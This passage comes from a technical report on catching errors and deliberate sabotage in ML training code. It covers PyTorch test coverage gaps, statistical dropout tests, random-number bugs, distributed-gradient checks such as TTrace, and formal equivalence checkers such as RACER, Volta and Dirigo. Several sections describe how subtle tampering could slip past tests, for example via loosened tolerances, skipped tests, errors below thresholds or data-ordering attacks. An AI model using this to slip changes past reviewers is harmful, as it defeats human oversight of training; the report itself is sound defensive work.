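| Optimizers | Adam left weights frozen on Apple GPUs | Compare several updates with a double-precision calculation (proposed) |
| Random operators | Some random-number functions failed to store their results on Apple GPUs | Run them on arrays with unusual layouts and check the statistics of the output (proposed) |
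| Communication between GPUs | A Triton-distributed kernel added partial sums to memory it hadn't cleared | Compare the combined gradient with one computed on a single GPU (proposed) |

Low-precision code may matter most, since training usually relies on 16-bit formats. A GPU can use entirely different code for bf16 and double precision, so the gradient tests, which use double precision, may never run the kernel that training depends on. These generated tests can't run at all on Apple GPUs, where PyTorch doesn't support double precision.

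Gradcheck doesn't work in bf16, as the estimate of zero for x³ showed. A test can instead round the inputs to bf16, compute the gradient from those same numbers in both formats, and measure the mean and maximum errors. Rounding only one set of inputs would mix the kernel's error with the effect of different inputs.

The standard array sizes are small because many tests reuse the same inputs and some of those tests are slow. PyTorch encourages developers to add a larger set of "reference inputs" for a few of the faster tests. Small arrays can miss errors that only appear above a certain size. The AI-written softmax kernel that treated each chunk of 1,024 numbers separately would have been correct on a row of 20. Testing a row of 1,025 would have exposed the error with almost no extra computing time, provided the comparison used a sensible tolerance.

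Some size errors appear only with much larger arrays. Code that uses signed 32-bit integers to index an array can fail past about 2.1 billion entries. A 50,000 × 50,000 matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 5 gigabytes in bf16, which is too much to test on every pull request but reasonable for a scheduled test.

PyTorch has separate OpInfo-based tests for compiled code. In version 2.6, *test_torchinductor_opinfo.py* marks bf16 as "not tested", so these tests also omitted the most common training format. They compile operators individually, while many compiler errors depend on how operators interact. For example, Li and colleagues traced many bugs to two variables sharing the same memory, which is unlikely to happen in a test of one operator with newly created inputs.

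PyTorch can also run its regular tests with compilation turned on, which covers longer pieces of code. AlignGuard, a tool from Li and colleagues that alters tests, can add conditions from past bugs. Both are most useful when run in the formats and sizes that training uses.

Optimizers need different tests because gradcheck checks derivatives, and an optimizer's update isn't supposed to be a derivative. PyTorch often speeds up optimizers with "foreach" operations, which update many arrays at once. These operations have their own OpInfo class and tests, outside the main database.

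Adam shows why an optimizer test needs several steps with changing gradients. On step k, with gradient g, it updates m and s, its running averages of the gradient and its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

and then moves the weight by about

η × (m / (1 − β₁ᵏ)) / √(s / (1 − β₂ᵏ))

where η is the learning rate and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Both averages start at zero, and the divisions by 1 − β₁ᵏ and 1 − β₂ᵏ correct for that. If g is the same at every step, the corrected averages are exactly g and g², so the weight always moves by about η. A test with a constant gradient would catch the frozen weights on Apple GPUs, but it would pass whatever values the code used for β₁ and β₂. Changing the gradient, and comparing both averages as well as the weights with a double-precision calculation, would reveal a wrong value.

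The Apple GPU errors also show that listing a property in OpInfo doesn't guarantee that tests cover it. Unusual memory layouts are on the list, yet the errors they triggered still reached users. A reviewer should therefore check that the relevant test ran on the device in question and covered outputs as well as inputs.

These tests can all miss errors in the code that connects operators. When DeepSpeed failed to copy most gradients to the optimizer, each operator involved could have been working correctly. Only a test of the whole training step would have detected the missing gradients.

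### Changes to the tests themselves

OpInfo entries are ordinary code, so a patch can change them along with the operator. These edits appear in the diff, and reviewers should treat them as part of the numerical change.

PyTorch automatically checks some of an entry's settings. If an entry leaves out a number format that the operator supports, a test of the supported formats should fail. If it declares that the operator has no second derivative, gradgradcheck doesn't run, but another test in PyTorch's gradient file checks that asking for one produces an error, so a false declaration would normally fail. No automatic check like this exists for settings that skip or relax a test, so a person has to judge them.

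| Edit | What the tests may then miss | What the reviewer can request |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a test | Any error that only this test would catch | A link to an issue, and an expected failure instead of a skip |
| Raising a tolerance | Larger errors | Measured errors of the old and new kernels |
| Switching to fast gradcheck | Errors in a few derivatives | A slow-mode result on a small array |
| Raising nondet_tol | Gradients that vary between runs | The operation responsible, and results from many repeated runs |
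| Removing or shrinking sample inputs | Errors that appear only in the removed cases | A run of the new code on the old inputs |

An expected failure is better than a skip because PyTorch still runs the test and reports when it unexpectedly passes. Ruberry's change converted many skips to expected failures, and its new checks led to corrections in many OpInfo entries, the descriptions PyTorch uses to generate the tests. Some of these entries had been wrong, though there was no sign of sabotage.

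Honest contributors have good reasons to make most of these edits. For example, when gradcheck finds that a gradient varies, its error message recommends raising nondet_tol as a workaround, with an instruction to file an issue first if the operator is new. A reviewer can ask for that issue and check whether its explanation fits the change. A patch that only makes an operator faster shouldn't normally need fewer sample inputs, and running the old tests on the new code is a quick way to check whether the edits were necessary.

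Which tests run depends partly on information outside the diff. PyTorch keeps its tools for tracking disabled and slow tests in a separate repository, and the program that handles merges can ignore failures that existed before the patch, so that contributors don't have to fix other people's errors. But if a matmul test is already failing, its failure doesn't clearly indicate a new mistake in matmul. Before approving a change to an operator, the reviewer should find its generated tests by name in the results and confirm that they ran and passed. If one was disabled or already failing, someone should repair it first or run an equivalent test by hand.

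## Can tests catch changes to randomness or to communication between GPUs?

Most kernel tests give old and new code the same input and expect nearly the same output. But a random operation should give a different output each time, and a collective operation has no output until several GPUs take part. Developers can still test random operations by reusing the same random numbers so that the output repeats, or by checking the statistics of many outputs. They can test collective operations by comparing a small distributed run with the same calculation on one GPU.

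### Where training uses random numbers

Random numbers control the initial weights, the order of the data, and dropout. Dropout sets each value to zero with probability p and, as PyTorch's documentation describes, multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same.

Some low-precision training also uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. Ordinary rounding to bf16 always turns 1.001 into 1. Stochastic rounding turns it into the next bf16 number, about 1.0078, 12.8% of the time and into 1 otherwise, so the average is 1.001. A test can round 1.001 a million times and check that the average is within 0.00001 of 1.001.

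A computer usually produces these numbers by arithmetic, starting from a number called the seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, describe the most common method:

next number = (a × current number + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the sequence begins 6, 1, 8, 11 and is the same every time. Philox, PyTorch's generator for GPUs, scrambles a counter instead, so each GPU thread can compute its own number without waiting for the others.

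Fixing the seed allows exact tests that take seconds and need no tolerance. If a patch shouldn't affect the random numbers, a reviewer can run the old and new code with the same seed and require identical bits. To protect the generator itself, a project can store the outputs of a published reference version for a few seeds and check the generator against them on every pull request.

Some legitimate patches change the output bits, for example when a faster dropout kernel uses the same random numbers in a different order. The author should say so in the description, and the reviewer then has to rely on statistical tests.

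### How many samples a dropout test needs

PyTorch tests dropout on 1,000 copies of the number 0.8, with a drop probability of 0.2. Each output should be 0 or 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the average must be within 0.05 of 0.8. Chance typically moves the average by about 0.013, so correct code almost never fails. But a kernel that dropped 22% of the values and kept the old scaling would usually pass too. If the kernel also adjusted the scaling to match the wrong rate, the average would stay near 0.8 whatever the rate. Counting the zeros reveals a wrong rate in either case, if the test uses enough values.

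Suppose a kernel's dropout rate is 0.101 instead of 0.100. The rate measured over n values has a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / n) = 0.3 / √n

With 1,000 values, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.0095, nearly ten times the difference the test must detect. With 4 million values, it is 0.00015. The test could then reject any measured rate more than four standard deviations, or 0.0006, from 0.100. Correct code would fail about once in 16,000 runs, and the flawed kernel would pass about once in 250. Four million values fit in a 2,000 × 2,000 array, so the test is fast enough to run on every pull request. Detecting a rate of 0.1001 as reliably would take 100 times as many values, so that check is better suited to a scheduled test.

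A widely used kernel would fail this strict test. The dropout code for FlashAttention by Dao (2024) makes each decision with one random byte, a number from 0 to 255, so that a single call to Philox covers 16 decisions. For a requested dropout rate of 0.1, it keeps a value if the byte is 229 or less. That is 230 of the 256 possibilities, so the true rate is 26/256, or about 0.1016. The code still scales the kept values for a rate of 0.1, which makes the average output 0.17% too small. AMD's attention kernel computes its threshold the same way.

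This looks like a deliberate trade of accuracy for speed. The documentation should give the actual rate, and the test should compare the kernel with that rate. Developers can also test the comparison exactly by feeding it all 256 byte values and checking that it keeps 230 of them, which catches a shifted threshold without sampling.

A kernel can have the correct dropout rate without dropping values at random. If it dropped every tenth value, its rate would be exactly 0.1, but it would never drop two neighbouring values. A random pattern with that rate would drop both values in about 1% of neighbouring pairs, so the test should count pairs as well. The backward pass also has to use the same pattern as the forward pass. Otherwise the gradient would be wrong, even if each pattern looked random. Dao's code uses the seed and each value's position to decide whether to drop it, so the backward pass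 can recreate the pattern instead of reading a stored copy. For ordinary dropout, a test can use inputs without zeros and check that the outputs and gradients are zero in the same places.

Statistical tests sometimes fail by chance, and developers learn to ignore tests that do this often. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) lists unset seeds and seeds that differ between libraries among the causes of unreliable tests in machine-learning projects. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but every run then checks the same sample. Projects can use a fixed seed for pull requests and run the test every night with new seeds, recording each one so that developers can reproduce a failure.

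### Duplicate numbers in data-loading workers

Processes that start a random number generator from the same state get the same numbers, even if the generator works perfectly. PyTorch often prepares training data in several worker processes, which may crop images or add noise at random. On Linux, it normally creates these workers by copying the main process, including the state of NumPy's random generator, so workers have all produced the same random numbers. In one demonstration with four workers, the first batch from each contained the same values.

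In April 2021, Pärnamaa described this bug in a blog post, *Using PyTorch + NumPy? You're making a mistake.* He had downloaded more than 100,000 public projects that used PyTorch and kept those that used NumPy's generator with several workers and were easy to analyse. Over 95% of these had the bug, including a PyTorch tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Giving each worker a different seed fixed only part of the problem, because PyTorch normally restarts the workers for each pass through the data, so they repeated the same numbers on every pass.

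PyTorch then began to seed NumPy automatically in each worker. PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* explains that NumPy and Python's own random module use the same algorithm, so giving both the same seed would make them produce matching sequences. The developers therefore derived a separate seed for NumPy. PyTorch now also supports workers that run as threads within one process, and gives each of these workers its own generator.

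A statistical test of a single worker would have passed, because each worker's numbers were properly random. The error appears only when a test compares workers. Such a test can start four workers, run two passes, and collect three numbers between 0 and 999 from each worker on each pass. All eight sets should be different. Any two would match by chance only about 28 times in a billion, so this small test is enough for every pull request that touches data loading.

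### Debian's broken generator

The same weakness once affected encryption keys. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, collected unpredictable data to seed its random number generator. In 2006, the memory checker Valgrind reported that some of this data came from memory the program had never filled. The OpenSSL developers had used that memory deliberately, but the warnings made it harder to find real errors in programs that used the library.

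Kurt Roeckx, who worked on Debian's OpenSSL package, asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing two lines of code. He wrote that he didn't know what effect this would have on the random number generator. Someone with an OpenSSL email address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

One of the two lines was harmless, but the other fed all the seed data into the generator. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that without that line, the only input that still varied much was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. This left 32,767 possible SSH keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

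The first version of the change had no effect, because Debian had edited a copy of the file that wasn't part of the compiled program. Kinkhorst (2008) notes in *Bug#363516* that the flaw took effect in a later version, which moved the edited file to the right place. A reviewer who saw only that move could easily have mistaken it for routine cleanup. Running the same tests on the compiled package before and after the move would at least have shown whether its behaviour changed.

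The flaw lasted from September 2006 until May 2008, when Debian published a security advisory by Weimer (2008), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 1571-1] New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. The advisory credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. According to a comment under Cox's post, Bello found the flaw by accident when he needed many prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

Debian never sent the finished patch to the OpenSSL project. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, thinks it very unlikely that OpenSSL would have accepted it. Cox argues that a developer who saw the old and new files side by side would probably have noticed the mistake. The public discussion made the change look approved, although nobody who knew the code had reviewed the actual patch. A project can prevent this by counting only approvals attached to the final diff.

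Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have found the flaw, because the output of any single process looked random. Running the program many times in a row might not have helped either, since Linux usually assigns process IDs in order. Today a tester could start the program in two fresh containers (isolated environments with their own process numbering) so that it gets the same ID in both. The flawed version would then produce the same output twice.

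Duplicate random numbers are a fault in training, and both cases show that a test has to compare separate processes to find them. A predictable generator isn't a fault, because training doesn't normally need secret random numbers.

### Research on deliberate attacks

Deliberate changes to randomness can do more damage than these accidents. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that changing only the order of the training data can ruin a model. In one experiment, accuracy fell by 80 percentage points to about 11%, but in another it fell by less than 2 points. Checking that every example appears once in each pass wouldn't detect this, because no data is missing or repeated. A better check recomputes the order from the seed with independent code and compares it with a log of the examples that actually reached the model. Comparing lists of numbers takes little compute,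 so this check can stay on during real training as well as in tests.

Dahiya and colleagues tampered with a random number generator to attack randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and uses the share of unchanged answers to certify how much disturbance a model can withstand. Altering one bit in every 64 made the certified figure wrong by a factor of up to 81. The generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, when they were run at their default settings.

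This result shows that a general set of randomness tests can miss an error that matters for a particular use. It is about certifying finished models, so it doesn't show that the same change would harm training. Dahiya and colleagues note that people rarely check whether their noise follows the normal distribution they asked for. Comparing the generator's output with stored reference outputs would catch the altered bits immediately, whatever their statistics. The stored outputs should include normally distributed numbers as well as raw bits, because the conversion from bits to normal numbers could also contain an error.

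### An average on four GPUs

In distributed training, GPUs need to use the same random numbers for some operations and different ones for others. All copies of a model need the same initial weights, but each should normally use its own dropout pattern. The GPUs also have to combine their gradients correctly after the backward pass.

Suppose four GPUs process equal numbers of examples and compute gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the same weight. An all-reduce adds them to get 20, and dividing by four gives the correct average of 5. The table shows the result when the code gets one part of this wrong.

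| Error | Gradient each GPU then uses | Do the copies of the model stay identical? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Yes |
| The code divides by 8 instead of 4 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | Yes |
| The GPUs average in two groups of two | 3, 3, 7, 7 | No |
| The fourth GPU sends an old value of 0 from its buffer | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes |
| The exchange never happens | 2, 4, 6, 8 | No |

In every case, each GPU finishes its work and gets an ordinary number, so nothing crashes. Comparing the weights across GPUs after an update catches the wrong group and the missing exchange, and this comparison can be bitwise because the copies should be identical. The comparison can't catch the wrong divisor or the old value, because all four GPUs make the same incorrect update.

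The effect of a wrong divisor depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, halving every gradient halves the step. With Adam, a constant factor almost cancels, unless the code also limits the gradient norm. A factor that changes from step to step doesn't cancel, and neither does an error that changes how much each GPU contributes.

A small test can catch all four errors if each GPU contributes a different number. If four GPUs contribute 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the sum should be 1,111 and the average 277.75. If every GPU contributed 1, the average would be 1 even with the wrong groups. To detect old values, the test should repeat the exchange with 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 and require a sum of 2,222. These numbers are exact in fp32, so the test needs no tolerance. It should call the same code that training uses, including the choice of group and the division, and it takes seconds on a machine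 with four GPUs.

This test won't catch every timing error. To save time, training software often sends some gradients while the GPU is still computing others, so an exchange can start before its data is ready. Repeating the test many times while the GPUs do other work makes such an error more likely to appear.

### How TTrace compares a distributed run with one GPU

Modern training also splits the model itself among GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides the arrays within a layer, pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and context parallelism divides a long text. Small tests of individual exchanges don't show whether all these parts work together correctly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a whole distributed training step with the same step on a single GPU.

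TTrace gives both runs the same initial weights and data. It records the inputs and outputs of each part of the model, the gradients, and the weights after the update. The developer supplies a short description of how each array is divided, and TTrace uses it to put the pieces back together. At this stage it can already find pieces that are missing, overlap, or should be identical but aren't. It then measures the difference between each reassembled array B and the reference array A:

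relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in A.

The single-GPU and distributed runs add numbers in different orders, so TTrace has to allow for rounding. To set its thresholds, it runs the single-GPU version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as the format's rounding error, ε. If these change the output of layer 20 by 2ε, for example, a difference of about that size between the single-GPU and distributed runs is probably rounding. Each array gets its own threshold, which partly answers Zhou and colleagues' objection that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in one array and a serious error in another.

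This works only if the model doesn't amplify small differences too much. Jiang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the expected error after L layers is roughly proportional to L × ε. For gradients, their bound multiplies the error by a constant C for each layer it passes back through. Over 128 layers, the error would grow about 3.6 times if C were 1.01, but about 200,000 times if C were 1.1, which would make the threshold useless. In their measurements with up to 128 layers, the errors stayed within a small multiple of ε.

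An error in an early part of the model makes most later results wrong too. To find the source, TTrace can replace each part's input with generated numbers that are identical in both runs. It seeds the generator with the input array's name, so the runs get matching values without exchanging them. Only the faulty part's output should then differ between the runs.

### What TTrace found

Jiang and colleagues tested TTrace on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine. They reproduced 11 known silent bugs in old versions, and TTrace detected them all. It also found three new bugs in the latest releases, and NVIDIA confirmed them.

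| Kind of error | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | 8 | The code scaled the loss incorrectly when several GPUs shared the batch |
| Wrong communication | 4 | GPUs exchanged data within the wrong group during 8-bit training |
| Missing communication | 2 | GPUs didn't synchronize the weights of a normalization layer |

One known bug selected the wrong word vectors when tensor parallelism was on. The loss took more than 4,000 steps to differ from the correct run's by 3%, and training the single-GPU reference for that long took 6 hours and 40 minutes. TTrace detected the bug in one step, taking 54 seconds.

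These results are strong evidence that a single-step comparison catches large mistakes, but weaker evidence that it catches subtle sabotage. In the two bugs that Jiang and colleagues plotted, the errors reached about 100ε. For bf16, ε is about 0.4%, so some arrays were wrong by around 40%. A deliberate error of 0.1% could be well below the threshold. Developers can run a second comparison in fp32, where ε is far smaller. Some fast kernels work only in low precision, so this run must use slower ones instead, but it can still check most of the communication code. Developers still need the bf16 run to check the fast kernels and to catch errors that occur only in low-precision training.

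A single relative error for a whole array can also hide a few bad entries. If an array has a million numbers of similar size and ten of them are wrongly zero, the relative error is √(10/1,000,000), or about 0.3%. Also reporting the largest error in any row would make these ten much easier to see.

TTrace also can't detect an error that both runs share. The wrong sign in InstanceNorm, for instance, would affect the single-GPU and distributed runs equally. Finding it requires separate kernel tests or a reference run that uses independently written kernels. The description of how arrays are divided is also part of the test, so a patch that changes it needs the same scrutiny as one that loosens a tolerance.

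One comparison on a small model takes 54 seconds, which is practical for every pull request that touches distributed code. The experiments used a machine with eight GPUs, so the test needs more compute than exchanging four numbers but far less than a trial training run. One of the new bugs appeared only when tensor and context parallelism were both on, so a project should also test combinations of features. Six on/off features give at most 64 combinations, which would take about an hour at the same speed and is reasonable to run every night.

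The reference model has to fit on one GPU, so the test can miss errors that occur only in very large models. Jiang and colleagues suggest moving part of the reference calculation to the CPU, or running the reference with a few distributed methods that developers have already checked. Even then, a pass applies only to the model and settings tested, whereas tools such as TrainVerify try to prove that a distributed plan is correct.

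## Can formal equivalence checking catch what tests miss?

Formal equivalence checking can catch changes that tests miss because a proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones tested. RACER, Vu and Tan's checker, produces such proofs for GPU kernels by comparing formulas for each number in the output array. But RACER and most similar tools ignore rounding, so a patch that only lowers precision needs other checks.

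### A bug in symbols

One bug in RACER's collection comes from vLLM, a library for running language models. It affected the rotary embedding, which encodes each word's position by rotating pairs of numbers. GPT-J models pair neighbouring numbers, while GPT-NeoX models pair each number in the first half of a list with its counterpart in the second half. vLLM used the GPT-NeoX pairing for both.

Suppose the list is x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, and let c and s be the cosine and sine of the rotation angle. The first output should be

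c·x₀ − s·x₁

but vLLM's kernel computed

c·x₀ − s·x₂

RACER obtains these formulas by working through the compiled PTX one instruction at a time. When an instruction loads an input, RACER records a symbol such as x₂, and when an instruction multiplies two values, it records their product. At the end it subtracts one formula from the other:

(c·x₀ − s·x₂) − (c·x₀ − s·x₁) = s(x₁ − x₂)

This isn't always zero. For example, it is 1 when s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. RACER returns these values as a counterexample, and a developer can run both kernels on them to confirm the bug.

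An ordinary test with an independent reference would also have caught the vLLM bug, because the outputs are very different. The advantage of symbolic checking is clearer for InstanceNorm, where RACER exposed a wrong sign even though the error was within the tolerance. RACER also treats memory that the program never filled as unknown, which exposed the Triton-distributed kernel that added its sums to leftover numbers.

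### Threads, repeated cells and undecided cases

The threads of a kernel often exchange numbers, so a formula can depend on which thread acts first. RACER runs each thread until it finishes or reaches a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another. Between barriers, it records which threads read and write each memory location. If one thread writes a number and another reads it with no barrier in between, RACER reports a data race, even if the order it used gave the right answer. When several threads add to a shared total, the order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so RACER combines the additions. If it can't establish that the order is harmless, it does not check the kernel.

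Proving every output cell separately would take too long. A simple version of the method timed out after 10 minutes on a softmax of only 4 × 64 numbers. But most cells are computed with the same formula on different inputs. In a matrix multiplication, every cell is the product of one row and one column. RACER proves one cell and then looks for a way to rename the inputs that turns its formulas into those of another cell. It checks the renaming for both kernels, so the proof doesn't extend to a cell with a different formula. For one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 8,192 cells in 71 seconds.

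Sometimes the algebra software can't determine whether two formulas are equal, partly because compilers turn functions such as logarithms into long sequences of instructions. RACER recognises these sequences and replaces them with the function's name. It also substitutes exact fractions for the variables in both formulas and compares the results. A difference proves that the kernels disagree, but a match at one point doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

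If equivalence has not yet been decided, RACER calls Z3, a general-purpose theorem prover, to search for an input on which the formulas give different results. This helps catch boundary errors, such as the one in attorch's Hardshrink.

When all of this fails, RACER returns "unknown". Of the 82 bugs in the study, it exposed 76 automatically, 35 of them through warnings about races or memory. Vu and Tan found the other six by reading the code of kernels with "unknown" results. A reviewer should therefore not accept a kernel with an "unknown" result without looking at it more closely.

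### Results on 2,408 kernels

| Result | Kernels | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1,698 | 70.5% | At least one proof and no sign of a bug |
| Bug candidate | 197 | 8.2% | A counterexample, an "unknown" result, or a race or memory warning |
| Refused | 499 | 20.7% | The kernel uses something RACER can't model |
| Timed out | 14 | 0.6% | No result within the time limit |

Vu and Tan compared some kernels with an independent implementation, some with a simple version that an AI agent had drafted, and some with the same kernel in a different configuration. In the last case, if the kernel's formula were wrong, both configurations would contain the error and the proof would still succeed. The first row therefore doesn't mean that 70.5% of the kernels are correct. For a patch to training code, the reference should be an independent implementation.

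The refused kernels include those whose memory addresses or branches depend on the data. These still need differential tests.

RACER is fast enough to run on pull requests. On a sample of 40 equivalent kernels, a check took 6 seconds on average, compared with 14.5 seconds without reusing proofs. When Vu and Tan made one dimension of the arrays four times larger, the average for 38 of these kernels was 30 seconds. Someone first has to describe the inputs, the outputs and the launch settings, such as the number of threads. Reviewers should read this description too, because RACER compares only the outputs listed in it.

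Vu and Tan also ran Volta, the most similar earlier checker, on the 82 bugs. It found 9 and, in 41 cases, stopped at an instruction it didn't support. Nvidia's compute-sanitizer found 18. The comparison is biased towards RACER because RACER helped to find all 82 bugs. Compute-sanitizer isn't meant to check formulas, so it would miss a wrong sign in a kernel that uses memory correctly.

### What Volta guarantees

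Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, prove that Volta's method is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the method finds two kernels equal, they give the same outputs for all real-number inputs. Completeness means that if it finds them unequal, their outputs differ for some input.

The theorems apply when the array sizes and the number of threads are fixed and no branch or memory address depends on the data. Volta rejects other kernels, such as those that sort numbers. Driscoll and colleagues also prove that if one order of the threads produces no race, every other order leads to the same formulas. Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed this proof.

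Softmax shows why the algebra can be difficult. For two numbers, the first output is

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁)

FlashAttention subtracts the larger number, M, from each exponent to keep the intermediate results from getting too large:

e^(x₀ − M) / (e^(x₀ − M) + e^(x₁ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns the second formula into the first. In real attention kernels, the formulas are so long that Z3 gave up on FlashAttention, while Volta proved the kernels equivalent in under three minutes. Volta relies on a theorem about sums of the form

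p₁e^h₁ + p₂e^h₂ + … + pₘe^hₘ

where the p's and h's are polynomials, the h's are all different, and none of them has a constant term. Such a sum is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Volta can therefore collect the terms with the same exponent and check whether their coefficients cancel.

Volta covers less than the theorems might suggest. It doesn't support square roots, which many normalization kernels need, and the completeness proof leaves out nested exponentials. Volta also checks only the first thread block, a group of threads that usually computes one tile of the output, and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way, so it would miss an error confined to a later block. Checking every block would catch such an error, and the work could be split across several computers, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that this may take too much computation for the largest models.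 RACER already runs all the blocks.

Volta also found races in three kernels from a well-known Nvidia tutorial on adding up numbers. The kernels relied on groups of 32 threads executing in lockstep, which later versions of CUDA no longer guarantee. A kernel can therefore be correct when reviewers approve it and become wrong after an upgrade, so a project should repeat its checks when it changes CUDA versions.

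### Checking one output for all inputs

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, September 2026) describes a different way to save time. Its tool, Dirigo, picks one output and checks it for every input, whereas a test checks every output for one input. Dirigo works well if a bug affects most outputs, even when only rare inputs reveal it.

In one example, a kernel should have added 64 numbers but added only 32 because a loop stopped too early. The next operation, GELU, turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero. With the usual test inputs, both the correct sum and the partial sum were strongly negative, so the final results were nearly the same. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, below the test's tolerance of 0.01. Dirigo compared the correct and faulty formulas for a single output, and the solver Z3 found an input for which their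 results clearly differed.

Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, all of which had passed KernelBench's test. They found bugs in 600 of them, or 8.6%. Of these, 374 had errors such as races or misuse of memory, and 226 computed the wrong result. For 218 of the 226, the first output Dirigo checked revealed the error. The median search across all 600 took about two seconds. Another 1,872 kernels either used features Dirigo didn't support or broke its assumptions.

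These errors were accidental, and two of them affected only about 0.3% and 0.1% of their kernels' outputs. A deliberate error might affect far fewer. Dirigo found both bugs because it starts with the edges of the array and with outputs that the code treats as special cases. A search in numerical order checked 668 outputs of one kernel and 9,083 of the other without finding either bug.

For an important patch, a project should therefore check every output. Biberstein and colleagues did this for 1,646 kernels and found them correct. They estimate that a complete check would take less than an hour for 58% of the kernels in which they found no bug, but up to seven years for the slowest. Checking smaller arrays or reusing proofs, as RACER does, could make the slow cases more practical.

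Dirigo also lets users declare that certain approximations count as equal. In these experiments, it accepted a common approximation of GELU in place of the exact function. Reviewers should check such settings as carefully as they check tolerances.

### Compilers and distributed plans

Proofs about individual kernels don't show that the program combines them correctly. Compilers such as Google's XLA use hundreds of rewrite rules to rearrange a model's operations, and one wrong rule could affect many models. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves such rules correct for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions.

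A rule equating two computations can hold for lists but not for tables. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, one side of the rule keeps the first three numbers (1, 2, 3), and the other keeps every other number (1, 3, 5). Both sides then replace everything after the first number with zero, so both give 1, 0, 0. In a table, the same step leaves the first row and first column unchanged, so the two sides still differ there.

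Arora and colleagues show that each rewrite rule has a number of dimensions beyond which no new kind of error can appear, so proving the rule up to that number proves it for all. Using their tool, TensorRight, they proved 115 of 175 rules from the XLA compiler, almost all in under a second. TensorRight can't express operations that depend on the memory layout, such as reshaping an array. Its proofs also apply to rules that the researchers restated in their own language, so XLA's code could still contain a mistake. Comparing results on small arrays before and after XLA applies each rewrite would help find one.

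TrainVerify checks the plan that divides a model among GPUs. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), it starts from a description of the undivided model and proves that the distributed plan computes the same thing. It works in stages and shrinks the arrays so that it can handle the largest models. A plan that divided the sum of four gradients by 8 instead of 4 would fail verification because its formula would be different. TrainVerify doesn't check the kernels or the communication library that carry out the plan. If a GPU sent an old value from its buffer, TrainVerify would miss the error because the plan would still be correct, but TTrace could catch it.

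Mirage, which searches for faster versions of tensor programs, accepts a small chance of error. It relies on the fact that two different formulas rarely agree at random points. If two polynomials of degree d differ and each variable takes one of N values at random, the chance that they agree is at most

d / N

For d = 10 and N = 1,000,000, that chance is 1 in 100,000, and a second random point reduces it to 1 in 10 billion. The test's arithmetic has to be exact, because rounding would bring back the need for a tolerance. Vu and Tan credit Mirage with formal guarantees, but Driscoll and colleagues argue that its procedure for formulas with exponentials has not been proven sound. For an especially important softmax or attention kernel, a project could confirm the result with Volta.

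### Proofs written alongside the code

*ProofWright* (2025) uses AI models to write proofs about CUDA kernels. One part shows that a kernel uses memory and threads safely, and another relates the kernel's results to a PyTorch description. Vu and Tan note that the proofs about a kernel's results cover only some kernels that process each number separately, such as activation functions. These proofs do not cover matrix multiplication.

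Kuiper is a language for writing GPU kernels together with machine-checked proofs that they compute a given formula. *KernelArmor* (2026) reports that researchers applied Kuiper's approach to AI-written kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. According to *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), Kuiper's proofs can also rule out data races, but not deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. A deadlock would at least be obvious, because training would stop. The larger obstacle is that the programmer has to write the proof for the fully optimized kernel, which is usually the most complicated version.

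To get around this, *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents first simplify the new kernel and the reference to use as few interacting threads as possible. Each simplified version must then match its original bit for bit in tests. Finally, the agents translate both simplified versions into Kuiper and prove that they compute the same formula. The agents write that formula from the reference alone, so the author of the new kernel can't influence it.

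Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took 14 kernels through the whole process and proved 11. Two used instructions that Kuiper didn't support. The last replaced an exponential with an approximation, so its formula was different. The median time was 2 hours and 23 minutes per kernel, which is reasonable for a kernel that a large training run depends on, but not for every pull request.

The weak point of this process is the bitwise tests. If the original kernel gives a wrong result only on an input that the tests don't include, the simplified version may be correct, and the proof will then succeed. The test inputs should therefore include every threshold and special case in the original code.

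The table summarizes what the tools prove.

| Tool | Level | What it proves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | PTX | Two kernels have the same outputs | The sizes and launch settings match those in use |
| Volta | PTX | Two thread blocks have the same outputs, without races or deadlocks | The other blocks behave like the first |
| Dirigo | PyTorch operations and PTX | The chosen outputs agree for all inputs | The unchecked outputs are also correct |
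| TensorRight | Compiler rewrites | A rule holds for arrays of any size | The compiler's code follows the rule |
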